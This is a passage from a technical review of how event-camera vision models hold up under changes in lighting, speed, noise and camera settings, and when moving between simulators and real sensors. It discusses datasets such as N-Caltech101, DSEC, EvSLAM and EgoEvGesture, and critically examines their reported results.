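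Their remedy was to record nearly every combination of conditions and camera settings. In a dark laboratory with one flicker-free lamp, a motorised rail carried 3D-printed targets past the camera at six speeds, from 0.3 to 3.3 metres per second, under three light levels. For one of their two cameras, they repeated each run with four thresholds for brightening, four for darkening, and three settings for how long a pixel ignores changes after an event. With two targets, this gave 6 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,728 recordings. The whole collection has 2,156 recordings, including some of vibrating bars and a spinning fan.

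The camera produced far fewer events at 100 lux than in brighter light, although 100 lux is not especially dim. Speed had less effect on the number of events, except at the lowest thresholds, where slow runs collected more noise because they lasted longer. At 3.3 metres per second, some recordings contained misplaced or corrupted events, because a camera and its cable can transmit only a limited number per second. Artificial Poisson noise does not include such errors. The rig also introduced an unplanned factor, because part of its drive belt came into view at the highest speed and added events.

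Cazzato and colleagues measured the camera's output and left comparing recognition programs for later work. Their recordings therefore don't show how much any of these changes would reduce accuracy, but researchers can use them to find out, including for combinations of changes.

Cazzato and colleagues count N-Caltech101 among the datasets that lack systematic control. Its makers controlled the conditions tightly, but they kept them constant, so the dataset contains no variation to study. Conditions in street recordings vary widely, but usually nobody has measured how much. To find the cause of a failure, researchers need conditions that vary by known amounts.

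### From synthetic damage to natural change

Researchers who work with other sensors mostly make such changes in software. Hendrycks and Dietterich established this approach in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test pictures, including blur, noise and fog, each at five strengths. Robo3D (2023) adds faults such as snow, fog and missing beams to data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. RobustSpring (2025) covers optical flow, the speed and direction at which points move across an image. It keeps the damage consistent from one frame to the next, because snowflakes that jumped about at random would create movement of their own. Kowalczyk and colleagues' noise tests take the same approach. N-ImageNet differs somewhat, because it changed the scene in front of the camera and recorded the camera's output.

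The main objection to these tests is that a model can become resistant to artificial damage without performing any better under natural change. Taori, Dave and colleagues found that resistance to artificial damage often gave their image models little or no resistance to natural change.

Tyagi and Ziegler (2026) give a similar example for event cameras in *Rate as a Feature, Not a Nuisance*. They studied the event rate, the number of events per second in a recording, which varies about 26-fold within N-Caltech101. To simulate faster or slower scenes, they divided every event's time by a factor between one eighth and eight. A small graph network averaged 60.9% on natural recordings but only 16.0% on the rescaled ones. Training on recordings with halved and doubled rates raised the average on rescaled recordings to 47.0%, while the average on natural recordings slipped to 60.3%. The training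 brought no benefit on natural recordings even in the group of event rates where the network did worst.

The test may have been too artificial. A camera that really moved twice as fast would not produce the same events in half the time, because its pixels respond at a limited speed. Rates eight times higher or lower than normal may also be rare in practice.

However, a network can become both more accurate on natural recordings and more resistant to synthetic changes. Tyagi and Ziegler gave the network the event rate as an extra input and trained it first on natural recordings, then on rescaled ones. It scored 67.2% on natural recordings and 50.3% on rescaled ones, compared with 61.7% and 47.4% for the same network when they used rescaled recordings from the start. Some objects produce more events than others, but the rate alone offered a weak shortcut for identifying them. A classifier given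 only the rate identified 16.5% of the objects, compared with 9.2% for always guessing the most common class.

The natural recordings in that comparison came from the same rig as the training data, so they are a mild test. N-Cars, which contains real street scenes, is closer to real-world use. On N-Cars, the method raised the average score on rescaled recordings from 84.9% to 87.9%, but accuracy on natural recordings barely changed, going from 93.9% to 93.5%. That accuracy was already high, so there was little room for improvement.

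Tyagi and Ziegler got a more encouraging result on the DVS128 gestures when they applied the method to a different network and separated the results by lighting. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 65.5% under the light labelled "lab", the hardest common condition, and by less than 3 points under LED and fluorescent lamps. They had changed only the event times in training, not the light, so some of the benefit carried over to a natural difference. However, the network also received the event rate as an input, and it is unknown how much the rescaled recordings contributed on their own.

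Failing a synthetic test is thus more informative than passing one. If adding a hundred false events lowers a network's score by 12 points, the network will probably also do badly with a real sensor's noise, and the check with real noise supports this. But a network may pass only because it was trained on data corrupted in the same way.

Kim, Hwang and Kim gave *Ev-TTA* a harder test on driving recordings made in uncontrolled conditions. They trained a classifier to recognise cars, trucks and buses from one day's recording and tested it on five other days. *Ev-TTA* improved accuracy on every day, but by 2 to 5 points, compared with an average of more than 10 on the N-ImageNet sets. It reduced the error in predicting a car's steering angle by only about 4 or 5%.

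There was also less accuracy to recover. Without any adjustment, the vehicle classifier scored 77.3% on the recording from its training day and between 70.5% and 83.4% on the others, beating its training-day score on two of the five days. Tests such as ImageNet-C can't reproduce such improvements because they only make the input worse.

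## Moving a model between simulators, cameras and datasets

In a transfer test, researchers train a model on one source of data and test it on another, such as a different camera, or a real camera instead of a simulated one. The score is hard to interpret on its own because the second source may be harder, so they also train the same kind of model on the second source and compare the results. If a detector tested on source B scores 75 when trained on B but 60 when trained on source A, the change of source lowered the score by 15 points. To find the cause, researchers change one property of the training data at a time, or replace part of it with data from B, and test again.

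Simulators suit this work because researchers can change one setting and generate the same scenes again. An event simulator uses closely spaced frames from a virtual scene or a video to compute which events a camera's pixels would emit. It can also supply exact labels, which are expensive to get for real recordings.

### Matching the contrast threshold

ESIM, a simulator from 2018, takes more frames when the picture is changing fast, which makes the event times more accurate (*UnrealEvent*, 2026). Researchers who trained networks on its output typically drew the thresholds from a bell curve centred on 0.18. In *Reducing the Sim-to-Real Gap for Event Cameras* (2020), Stoffregen, Scheerlinck and colleagues asked whether real cameras had similar thresholds. Nobody had published the thresholds of the existing recordings, so they estimated them from the number of events per pixel per second, since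 a higher threshold produces fewer events from the same scene. By this measure, a threshold of 0.2 to 0.5 suited IJRR, an older collection of recordings. MVSEC, which contains driving and indoor drone flights, needed a higher one. These estimates are rough because faster movement also raises the event rate.

They then simulated the same scenes at five thresholds, trained a network on each version to turn events back into ordinary video, and tested each network on real recordings. The table shows the error as measured by LPIPS, which compares how a network trained on photographs responds to the reconstructed and true images; lower is better. HQF is a set of recordings that Stoffregen and colleagues made themselves.

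| Threshold in training | HQF | IJRR | MVSEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Full range | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

The best threshold was low for IJRR and high for MVSEC, as expected from the event rates. The worst threshold raised the error by 20% on IJRR and 8% on MVSEC. Training on the full range of thresholds came first or second on all three datasets, so a team that doesn't know its camera's threshold can train on a wide range with little increase in error.

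The effect on optical flow was smaller. The researchers scored flow by moving each event back along its predicted path and measuring how much sharper the resulting image became. A score of 1 means no improvement. On MVSEC, single thresholds scored between 1.14 and 1.22, and the full range scored 1.24. On IJRR, every choice scored between 1.42 and 1.46.

The paper's best-known figures are larger, at 20 to 40% less error in video reconstruction and up to about 15% better optical flow. But these compare the retrained networks with the published originals, whose training differed in more than the threshold. The new training scenes also had more varied movement and added noise, and the original flow network was trained on real driving recordings instead of simulated ones. The table supports the claim that a mismatched threshold hurts performance, but thresholds probably account for only part of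 these larger gains.

Adding noise to the training data also had mixed effects. Stoffregen and colleagues added random values and a few hot pixels. When the video network trained on sequences of 40 steps, the noise cut the LPIPS error by 14% on HQF, 11% on MVSEC and 2% on IJRR. With sequences of 120 steps, the error rose slightly on all three, although a simpler pixel-by-pixel measure improved on two of them.

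### What later simulators added

ESIM varied the threshold between pixels but otherwise assumed a nearly ideal camera. Hu and colleagues added the slow response in dim light and both kinds of background activity in v2e. To test whether this helped, they converted the original Caltech101 pictures into synthetic events under three settings, trained networks on them, and tested the networks on the real N-Caltech101 recordings. Training on ideal events gave 82.4% accuracy, on bright-light events with a little noise 81.9%, and on dark, noisy events 81.7%. Training on all three gave 83.4%, compared with 86.7% for real events. On these brightly lit recordings, realistic noise alone didn't help, and combining the settings added about one point. A network trained on all three settings and then on real events reached 87.9%, so the synthetic data was useful as a supplement to real data.

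Some newer simulators model the sensor in more detail. DVS-Voltmeter (2022) lets thresholds change over time and includes the effect of temperature. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *BlinkFlow*, judged DVS-Voltmeter's events more realistic than those of ESIM or v2e, but DVS-Voltmeter ran about six times slower than ESIM on an ordinary processor. V2CE (2024) learns from real recordings which events a video should produce. *Hybrid Event Frame Sensors* (2025) describes a simulator whose noise settings come from measurements of particular cameras.

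Other developers have concentrated on speed, so that a simulated robot can react to events as they arrive. *EVIS* (2026) and *EsaacSim* (2026) both add event cameras to NVIDIA's robot simulator, though *EsaacSim* has not yet compared its events quantitatively with a real camera's. *Neurosim* (2026) argues that simulated events should transfer better than simulated images because events record only changes in light. This is an expectation, and transfer still depends on the quality of the simulator. *EVIS* cites a detector trained on a crude simulator's events that reached only about 7% of the performance of one trained on faithful simulation.

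### A traffic detector trained in CARLA

CARLA is a driving simulator with a built-in event camera. In *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, Tan, B N and Chakravarthi (2025) used it to film virtual traffic from fixed positions at four road junctions. They trained seven copies of a detector to find vehicles and pedestrians, each on about 38 minutes of data. They trained the first copy only on simulated events. For each later copy, they replaced another seventh of the simulated data with real traffic recordings from the eTraM dataset.

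The detectors were scored by mean average precision (mAP), on which a perfect detector scores 100. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. A box is correct if it overlaps a labelled box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes offset sideways by two pixels share 80 of 120 square pixels, an overlap of 67%, so the detection passes a 50% requirement and fails a 75% one. Accepting less confident boxes finds more of the objects (higher recall) but usually lets in more false detections (lower precision). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. The mAP averages this again over the classes of object and, in the usual version, over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

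| Real share of training data | Validation mAP | Mixed day and night test mAP | Night test mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.28 | 4.26 | 4.22 |
| 14.3% | 18.98 | 6.63 | 5.94 |
| 28.6% | 30.53 | 10.31 | 7.11 |
| 42.9% | 31.67 | 10.61 | 8.25 |
| 57.1% | 31.23 | 12.18 | 12.19 |
| 71.4% | 33.16 | 13.01 | 12.21 |
| 85.7% | 12.21 | 15.69 | 12.63 |

Both test scores rose at every step, and the mixed score almost quadrupled. This is fairly good evidence that a minute of real recording was more useful than a minute from CARLA, though it is harder to say how much more.

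The paper describes its test sets inconsistently, as entirely real in one place and as 52.9% real, like the validation set, in another. The scores fit the first description better. The detector trained only on simulation scored 18.28 in validation but 4.26 in testing, and those scores should have been much closer if nearly half the test data had been simulated.

Detectors trained mostly on real data also scored low, with the best reaching only 15.69. No detector was trained entirely on real events, so there was no comparison to show what was achievable. The simulator could explain the low scores, but so could the small amount of training data or difficult scenes.

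The validation scores barely changed at the first step, jumped at the second, and fell sharply to 12.21 for the detector that did best on the mixed test. Tan and colleagues suggest overfitting or a mismatch with the half-simulated validation set, but they trained only one detector per mixture, so one bad training run could also explain the drop. At the second step, average precision at 50% overlap rose from 26 to 68, while at 75% overlap it stayed near 20. The detector was finding many more objects but placing its boxes loosely, perhaps because the labelled boxes in CARLA and eTraM fit their objects differently.

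### Forward motion in driving datasets

A network that estimates optical flow can take a shortcut if the camera nearly always moves the same way. When a car drives straight ahead, everything in view appears to spread outwards from one point near the horizon. For a stationary object at distance Z, seen x pixels to the side of that point and y pixels below it, the flow is

(xV/Z, yV/Z),

where V is the speed of the car. The direction depends only on where the pixel is. On a flat road, the distance depends on the pixel's position as well. With a camera at height h and a focal length of f pixels, Z = fh/y, so the road moves down the image at

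y²V/(fh).

A road pixel twice as far below the horizon moves four times as fast. A network that has learned this pattern needs little from the events beyond the car's speed, and it will make errors when the camera climbs, slides sideways or spins.

DSEC, a widely used optical flow benchmark, contains only driving data. MVSEC also has indoor drone flights, but researchers commonly train on one of its driving sequences and test on another, as *Lightweight Event-based Optical Flow Estimation via Iterative Deblurring* (2022) does.

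Stoffregen and colleagues compared a network trained on driving data from MVSEC with their own network, trained on simulated scenes with varied movement. They measured endpoint error, the distance in pixels between the predicted and true movement of a point. On a driving sequence, the MVSEC-trained network had the lower error, 0.49 against 0.68. On three indoor flights, its errors were 1.03, 1.72 and 1.53, about the same as the 1.10, 1.74 and 1.50 that result from always predicting no movement. Their own network's errors on those flights were 0.56, 0.66 and 0.59.

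The case of DSEC is less clear. *Secrets of Event-Based Optical Flow* (Shiba, Aoki and Gallego, 2022) introduced a method, now known as MultiCM, that needs no training. It adjusts the estimated flow until events from the same edge line up. MultiCM beat the trained networks on MVSEC's indoor flights but did far worse than them on DSEC. Shiba and colleagues had suggested that a network trained on driving data might overfit to it, which could explain why the trained networks did better on DSEC.

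In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *A Comparative Study of Model-based and Learning-based Optical Flow Estimation methods*, Dinucu-Jianu (2024) tested this idea by retraining two networks, IDNet and TMA, on BlinkFlow, whose 3,362 training scenes Li and colleagues had rendered with random movements of the camera and objects. If the networks owed their lead on DSEC entirely to forward motion, retraining should have removed that lead. The table gives the endpoint error on DSEC in pixels.

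| Method | Trained on DSEC | Trained on BlinkFlow |
|---|---|---|
| IDNet, finer resolution | 0.72 | 1.84 |
| IDNet, coarser resolution | 0.77 | 1.96 |
| TMA | 0.74 | 1.94 |
| MultiCM (no training) | 3.47 | 3.47 |

The retrained networks still beat MultiCM easily, so learning the forward pattern cannot fully explain their lead. Dinucu-Jianu thinks MultiCM has trouble with the long distances that points travel between measurements in DSEC. But the networks' errors were about two and a half times as large as when they were trained on DSEC. Forward-motion bias and the change from a real camera to a simulator may each account for some of that increase.

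Limited training probably contributed as well, since the IDNet versions used only a third of BlinkFlow. *EDCFlow* (2025) reports a much smaller increase for another network, E-RAFT, whose error was 0.80 after training on DSEC and 1.41 after training on BlinkFlow.

Li and colleagues' transfer tests partly fit the idea of a bias. They trained three networks on DSEC and on BlinkFlow and tested them on MVSEC. Training on BlinkFlow instead of DSEC reduced the error by 19 to 34% on the indoor flights. On MVSEC's driving sequences, where DSEC's forward pattern still applies, the effect ranged from a 2% increase in error to an 11% reduction. However, when they trained E-RAFT on MVSEC driving and tested it on DSEC driving, the error was 11.24 pixels, compared with 1.34 after training on BlinkFlow. Both datasets show a car moving ahead, so the direction of travel can't have been the main problem. *Secrets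 of Edge-Informed Contrast Maximization for Event-Based Vision* (2024) notes that points in MVSEC move by less than about 10 pixels, whereas in DSEC they move by up to 210.

Training data matters just as much for optical flow from ordinary cameras. In *FlyingDrones* (2026), a benchmark of small, distant drones, the choice of training datasets affected the results far more than the network's design. A GMFlow network trained only on FlyingChairs, a synthetic dataset with two-dimensional movement, had an error of 4.37 pixels on the drones, compared with 2.00 for the best GMFlow version.

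### Separating the camera from the scene and the labels

Most transfer tests change several things at once, even when both datasets are real. *EventFly* (2025) evaluates networks that assign every pixel to a class such as road or building. A network trained on recordings from a car and tested on recordings from a drone scored 15.04 out of 100 for average overlap between predicted and true regions. A network trained on drone recordings scored 42.90. A drone's camera views the ground from above, moves differently and captures a different mix of objects, and the two scores are not enough to determine which of these differences caused the lower score.

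Labels can also differ between datasets. DSEC's ground truth for flow comes from a laser scanner and leaves out independently moving objects, while BlinkFlow's comes from the renderer and includes them. As Shiba and colleagues point out, a network trained on DSEC has learned from the same type of ground truth that the benchmark uses to score it. Part of its advantage over a network trained on BlinkFlow may therefore come from this match in labels.

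Hu and colleagues' N-Caltech101 test is easier to interpret because the synthetic and real events came from the same pictures, with the same labels, so most of the 3.4-point loss must be due to the simulator. They also made synthetic events from the ordinary video frames of an MVSEC driving recording. A car detector trained on them reached an average precision (at 50% overlap) of 62.5 on real daytime events, compared with 70.4 for one trained on real events. These losses are modest compared with the near-quadrupling in the CARLA study. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but differences in scenes and labels may well explain much of the poor result in the CARLA study.

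Even this design cannot always separate the effects of the sensor from those of the scene. When Hu and colleagues simulated night driving by slowing every pixel's response, the resulting detector did worse on real night recordings than a standard detector working from ordinary video frames. In the real recordings, the car's headlights lit the middle of the view, so edges there stayed sharp, but the simulation had blurred the whole scene.

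In *Sensor Generalization for Adaptive Sensing in Event-based Object Detection*, Saha, Schuster and Stricker (2026) isolate the effect of the sensor by staying inside the CARLA simulator. They drive a virtual car along the same routes with 14 camera settings, varying the thresholds, the pause after each event and the field of view, first separately and then together. They train a detector mostly on the extremes of each range, then test it in unseen towns on values in between and on new combinations. This can show which settings a detector is sensitive to, but whether a real camera would cause the same losses depends on how faithfully CARLA imitates one.

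## Event cameras in fast motion, darkness and the open air

Several research groups have recorded event-camera data in conditions that earlier benchmarks left out, such as fast flight, near-darkness, a shaking camera and rain. Scoring a model on these recordings requires correct answers to compare against, and to get them the groups have nearly always staged part of the scene. Most of these datasets are therefore between controlled datasets and field recordings.

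The most thorough work concerns robots that track their own movement. A visual odometry program estimates a camera's path by following points or edges from one moment to the next. A program for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) also builds a map, so it can correct its estimate of the path when the camera returns to a familiar place. In *Event-based SLAM Benchmark for High-Speed Maneuvers*, Zhong, Niu and colleagues (2026) audited the existing datasets for these tasks, made new recordings called EvSLAM, and tested eleven programs on them.

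### Faults in earlier datasets

Many robots carry two event cameras side by side so that a program can judge distance from the small difference between the two views. Because the cameras see nearly the same scene, they should produce similar numbers of events. Zhong and colleagues counted the events in two recordings from each of four public datasets. The left and right counts differed by about 10% in the best cases and by 86% in the worst, although the counts they list for the worst case give a difference of 80%. They consider differences below 10% harmless.

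They suspect poor focus is an overlooked cause. A badly focused lens smears fine detail, so the brightness at each pixel changes less and faint edges stay below the contrast threshold. To correct the focus, they point both cameras at a flickering checkerboard and turn the focus rings until the event rates peak and match. Different camera settings or lost data could also explain the mismatch, and they did not test these causes separately. A program cannot match an edge that only one camera recorded, so the mismatch may make programs look worse than they are.

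The audit also checked whether fast datasets are really fast. Motion blur depends on how quickly the scene crosses the image, which depends on distance as well as speed. When a camera moves at speed V, an object directly to its side at distance Z crosses the view at

V/Z radians per second.

A car driving at 15 metres per second past buildings 30 metres away has a speed-to-distance ratio of 0.5 per second. A drone flying past a box 2 metres away has a ratio three times as high, 1.5 per second, even though it is moving at only 3 metres per second.

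Zhong and colleagues computed the optical flow in selected recordings from several datasets and divided it by the size of the image. M3ED, a dataset presented as high-speed, had some of the smallest values, similar to the ordinary driving in DSEC, because most of the scenery was far from its cameras. VECtor and TUM-VIE contain faster flow, but mostly from people shaking a camera indoors, and UZH-FPV contains only drone flights. The measurements are rough because they rely on greyscale frames, which blur in fast motion. Still, a program that does well on M3ED has been tested on little fast image motion.

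### Recording in a motion-capture arena

For the new recordings, the researchers built a rig with two event cameras, two greyscale cameras, a colour camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. They mounted it on a drone, a motorised slider, a robot arm and a wheeled robot. The 18 recordings they scored last 6 to 48 seconds, and the drone reached 8.6 metres per second.

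The true path came from a motion-capture system, whose fixed cameras locate the robot to within a millimetre, so every recording took place in an arena those cameras could cover. The drone flew set patterns such as ellipses, figure-eights and S-curves inside safety nets, with striped boxes in view. The other robots worked in a smaller area with plenty of visual texture. All the routes included loops, which help any program that can recognise a place it has visited.

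The motion-capture system also added infrared light, which both the event cameras and the greyscale cameras detect. The researchers usually left it unfiltered because it gave the cameras more signal. They fitted infrared filters only for the dark and high-contrast recordings, to reduce the light further.

The researchers made the recordings in two batches. The seven in the first batch had ordinary light and mostly sharp greyscale frames, so programs that used frames did well. For the eleven in the second batch, they made the cameras turn faster and added dim scenes and scenes with high dynamic range, which contain very bright and very dark areas at once. They wanted to blur the frames and so show the potential of event cameras more clearly. Because the second batch was meant to favour event cameras, their poor results on it are more convincing.

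### Errors in ordinary and difficult light

The main score is the absolute trajectory error. At each of n moments, the scoring program measures the distance e between the estimated and true positions. The error is the root mean square of these distances:

√((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n).

Squaring gives large mistakes extra weight. A program that is 10 centimetres off for nine-tenths of a flight and 1 metre off for the rest gets an error of 33 centimetres, although its average distance from the true path is 19 centimetres.

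The table gives the average error in metres for five of the programs. Zhong and colleagues did not test every program on both batches.

| Program | Sensors used | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperEvent | Event cameras, frame cameras, inertial sensor | 0.064 | – |
| DPVO | One frame camera | 0.127 | 0.603 |
| VINS-Fusion | Two frame cameras, inertial sensor | 0.188 | 1.103 |
| SDEVO | Two event cameras | 0.271 | 0.921 |
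| ESVIO | Event cameras, frame cameras, inertial sensor | – | 0.512 |

SDEVO, which uses only events, had a higher error than the frame-based DPVO in both batches. But the batches contain different recordings, so the rise in error between them could come from harder routes as well as worse light. A more informative comparison uses recordings in which the same robot made the same kind of movement at nearly the same speed under different light.

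| Movement | SDEVO, ordinary light | SDEVO, difficult light | DPVO, ordinary light | DPVO, difficult light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, figure-eight | 0.881 | 1.935 | 0.333 | 0.352 |
| Drone, S-curves | 1.502 | 2.044 | 1.743 | 2.300 |
| Slider | 0.115 | 0.197 | 0.147 | 0.124 |
| Robot arm, dim light | 0.069 | 0.261 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| Robot arm, high dynamic range | 0.069 | 0.512 | 0.059 | 0.087 |

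SDEVO's error rose in all five comparisons, by 36% in the smallest case and more than sevenfold in the largest. DPVO's error changed much less, from a 16% fall to a 47% rise. Each figure comes from a single short recording, so the exact size of each change is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent. It is the opposite of what one would expect from the usual case for event cameras.

However, Zhong and colleagues rescaled DPVO's paths to fit the true ones before scoring, which helped its score. DPVO uses one camera, through which a large room and a small model of it can look the same, so it can work out the shape of a path but not its size. SDEVO had to work out the size from the difference between its two cameras' views. If a path extends 5 metres either side of its centre, a 5% error in its size puts the furthest points 25 centimetres off, about twice DPVO's average error in the first batch.

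DEVO, the single-camera program that SDEVO extends, has a similar design to DPVO, and its results were rescaled in the same way. Its average error in the first batch was 0.461 metres, compared with DPVO's 0.127, although it was slightly better on the robot arm and much better on the slider. Rescaling therefore does not fully explain why the event-based programs did worse in that batch. The researchers did not score DEVO on the second batch. Some of SDEVO's decline there may be due to errors in scale, since noise makes it harder to match the two event cameras' views, and rescaling removed any such errors from DPVO's score.

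### Why darkness and speed combine badly

In ordinary light, higher speed alone did little harm to SDEVO on the drone. When the drone circled at up to 8.6 metres per second instead of 6.9, the error rose from 0.373 to 0.388 metres. On straight flights, it fell from 0.418 to 0.344 metres although the top speed rose by half. But EvSLAM has no slow recordings in the dark, so it cannot show whether darkness alone would have caused the damage. The way a pixel works gives good reason to expect speed and darkness together to do more harm than either alone.

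Pixels respond more slowly in dim light because their light sensors supply less current. *Event-based Vision* describes a pixel that could follow flicker of up to about 3,000 cycles a second in bright light, but only 300 with a thousandth of the light. Other cameras and settings can be much slower in the dark. In the test by Hu and colleagues, for example, a moving edge left a smear of about 15 milliseconds.

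Consider a bright stripe that covers a pixel for a time T. If the pixel settles with a time constant τ, it registers a share

1 − exp(−T/τ)

of the change in log brightness before the stripe moves on. Suppose the stripe is twice as bright as its background, a change of 0.693, and the contrast threshold is 0.3. With τ = 1 millisecond, the pixel emits two events as the stripe arrives, whether the stripe stays for 20 milliseconds or 5. With τ = 15 milliseconds, it emits one event if the stripe stays for 20 milliseconds and none if it stays for 5. At the higher speed, the stripe has become invisible.

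Very dim light also weakens the contrast, because a small current flows through the pixel even in complete darkness. When this dark current equals the current produced by the background, the stripe's two-to-one contrast shrinks to three-to-two. The change in log brightness is then 0.405, enough for only one event however slowly the stripe moves.

False events occur at any camera speed and become more frequent in the dark. Graca and Delbruck found that the pixel's output stage smooths away most of the electrical jitter in bright light, but not in dim light. In their simulations of dim light, the random arrival of photons caused only about a quarter of the noise power. The rest came from the pixel's transistors, so better circuits might reduce it.

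Zhong and colleagues raised the event cameras' sensitivity by one level for the dark and high-contrast recordings, which picks up fainter edges but also more noise. In the high-contrast figure-eight flight, the events showed only a few clear edges among a lot of noise, while the greyscale frames were blurred but still usable.

The sensor may not cause all of the loss. DEVO was trained on simulated events, and SDEVO builds on DEVO. If the simulation lacked realistic low-light noise, a network trained on dark recordings might do better with the same cameras.

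### Combining sensors, and running in real time

Frames and events tend to fail under different conditions. Frames show plenty of detail until the camera turns quickly. Events can keep up with fast turns as long as there is enough light. The inertial sensor works equally well in the dark, but its errors build up without correction.

ESVIO gives the clearest evidence that the combination helps, because its developers built it by adding events to VINS-Fusion. On the second batch, its average error was 0.512 metres, less than half of VINS-Fusion's 1.103. On the drone flight with the fastest spin, adding events cut the error from 2.365 to 0.742. Zhong and colleagues write that ESVIO did best on every recording, but their figures show VINS-Fusion with a lower error on one, where ESVIO's was about 1.1 metres. ESVIO's average error was also only slightly lower than DPVO's 0.603. DPVO used a single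 camera, though its results were rescaled. Rankings changed again on a separate score for velocity.

These errors don't account for processing time, which matters for a flying robot. On the circling drone flight with a top speed of 6.9 metres per second, a version of SuperEvent without frames had an error of 0.189 metres. This version took about 160 milliseconds to prepare and match its events on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. At top speed, the drone would travel 1.1 metres before the result was ready.

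Higher resolution makes the delay worse. The researchers filmed one outdoor scene with three event cameras side by side. The highest-resolution camera had about ten times as many pixels as the lowest-resolution one but produced 109 times as many events. The cameras were different models with their default settings, so resolution may not explain the whole difference. On high-resolution recordings from another dataset, SuperEvent took about 760 milliseconds for the same steps.

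### Recognising actions with a shaking camera

*DarkShake-DVS* (Chen, Xu and Pan, 2026) combines darkness and camera movement in an action-recognition dataset. It has 18,041 clips of 15 people performing 62 actions, including sweeping, hammering a nail and CPR. Light at the recording locations averaged 1 to 3 lux, according to the paper's supplement. The supplement describes such light as ideal for event cameras, with little noise, which is hard to reconcile with the noisy recordings of EvSLAM.

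The darkness was real, but the performers acted out a fixed list of actions, and the person holding the camera shook it on purpose. Chen and colleagues then discarded clips with badly performed actions, faulty sensor readings or very few events. This makes sense for a training set, but a camera in use would also record badly performed actions and stretches with few events.

Their recognition method first uses the camera's gyroscope to undo the shaking. For an event x pixels from the centre of the image, with a focal length of f pixels, a sideways camera rotation of θ is corrected by moving the event to

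x′ = f tan(arctan(x/f) − θ).

With a focal length of 300 pixels, a rotation of one degree moves an event at the centre by about 5 pixels and an event 150 pixels from the centre by 6.5. The formula corrects only for rotation. Correcting for sideways movement as well would require knowing the distance to every object. Chen and colleagues assumed a constant distance, which was reasonable because they kept the camera at about the same distance from the performers throughout their recordings. The assumption would be less reasonable for a person walking through a crowded street.

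The paper reports two slightly different sets of results for the same network. In the figure that introduces the method, the correction raises accuracy from 87.62% on raw events to 91.53%. In the result tables, accuracy rises from 88.61% to 91.35%, a gain of 2.7 points, or about 49 of the roughly 1,800 test clips. The correction also helped ten of the other eleven networks tested, so it probably does improve accuracy, though the exact gain is uncertain.

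It is less clear whether the 91% would hold for new users. Chen and colleagues used 60% of the clips for training, 30% for validation and 10% for testing, but they do not say whether they kept each performer's clips in a single set. If they divided the clips at random, nearly everyone in the test set would also have appeared in the training set.

The experiment does not measure a transfer gap either. Chen and colleagues trained the networks on dark, shaken clips, tested them on other clips of the same kind, and did not test any network trained only on calm, well-lit recordings. They used the gyroscope to sort the clips into low, medium and high shaking but reported only overall accuracy. Separate scores for the three groups would have shown how much the shaking mattered.

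DarkShake-DVS was not an especially hard benchmark, despite its harsh recording conditions. The same network design scored 53.21% on HARDVS, which has 300 actions, and 51.99% on DailyDVS-200, which has 200. DarkShake-DVS may have been easier because it has only 62 actions and 15 performers. Three state-space models, a newer family of networks, scored only 61% to 68% on raw events. Chen and colleagues suspect that shaking lowers the models' accuracy, but there is no steady version of the clips for comparison, so their design or training could equally be the cause.

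### A camera on the head

It matters a great deal for *EgoEvGesture* whether the same people appear in training and testing. For this dataset, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fixed two event cameras to a bicycle helmet. Ten people wore it and performed 38 hand gestures at least four times each in normal light and in low light. They could move their heads freely, so the cameras recorded events from head movements as well as from the hands.

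Wang and colleagues divided the 5,419 clips in two ways. In one, they trained on three-quarters of each person's clips and tested on the rest. In the other, they trained on seven people and tested on the remaining three. The table gives the accuracy of five networks under both divisions and after separate training on the DVS128 gestures.

| Network | Same people | New people | DVS128 Gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
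| Wang and colleagues' network | 99.1% | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Assembly | 98.9% | 59.6% | 91.3% |
| EventPoint | 98.6% | 30.0% | 76.1% |
| EventEgo3D | 97.4% | 36.4% | 81.8% |
| S-TLLR (spiking network) | 50.0% | 30.2% | 97.0% |

The best network scored 36 points lower on people it had not trained on. Having less training data cannot explain much of this drop, since training on seven of the ten people uses almost as many clips as training on three-quarters of everyone's clips. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only three test people. One of the 38 gestures was a free movement that each person invented, which no network could be expected to recognise in a stranger, but it makes up too little of the dataset to account for most of the loss.

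The scores on familiar people were also almost useless for choosing a network. Assembly and EventPoint were 0.3 points apart on familiar people but almost 30 points apart on new ones. The DVS128 benchmark, which tests networks on people who aren't in its training data, ranked those two correctly. However, S-TLLR and Wang and colleagues' network were level on that benchmark, even though the latter did twice as well on new people wearing the helmet. S-TLLR used its developers' published settings, which may have suited the older dataset better.

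A company selling gesture-controlled glasses could ask each buyer to record some examples. Testing on people who also appear in the training data would then be closer to real use, but the company would still need to test on recordings from another day, when the glasses would sit slightly differently.

The best network scored almost the same on new people in normal light (62.8%) and low light (62.5%). This does not contradict the EvSLAM results, because Wang and colleagues raised the cameras' sensitivity in low light and trained the network on both conditions. They don't report how dark it was. Their task is also easier for the sensor, because the hands move close to the camera and there are no distances to measure.

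In both tests, the researchers staged mainly the behaviour. Participants performed gestures from a list, and the researchers cut each recording at the start and end of the gesture. Glasses in daily use would have to detect gestures in a continuous stream of events and ignore other movements, such as the wearer scratching an ear or reaching for a cup. Neither test measures how often a network would mistake such movements for commands.

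### A playground in sun and rain

For the 2021 dataset *DVS-OUTLAB*, Bolten, Pohle-Fröhlich and Tönnies mounted three event cameras on six-metre masts around a public children's playground in Germany and monitored it over several months. They published almost seven hours of recordings, with about 48,000 labelled regions. The labels cover people, dogs, bicycles and balls, as well as rain, insects, birds, moving tree shadows, passing clouds and the slight swaying of the masts.

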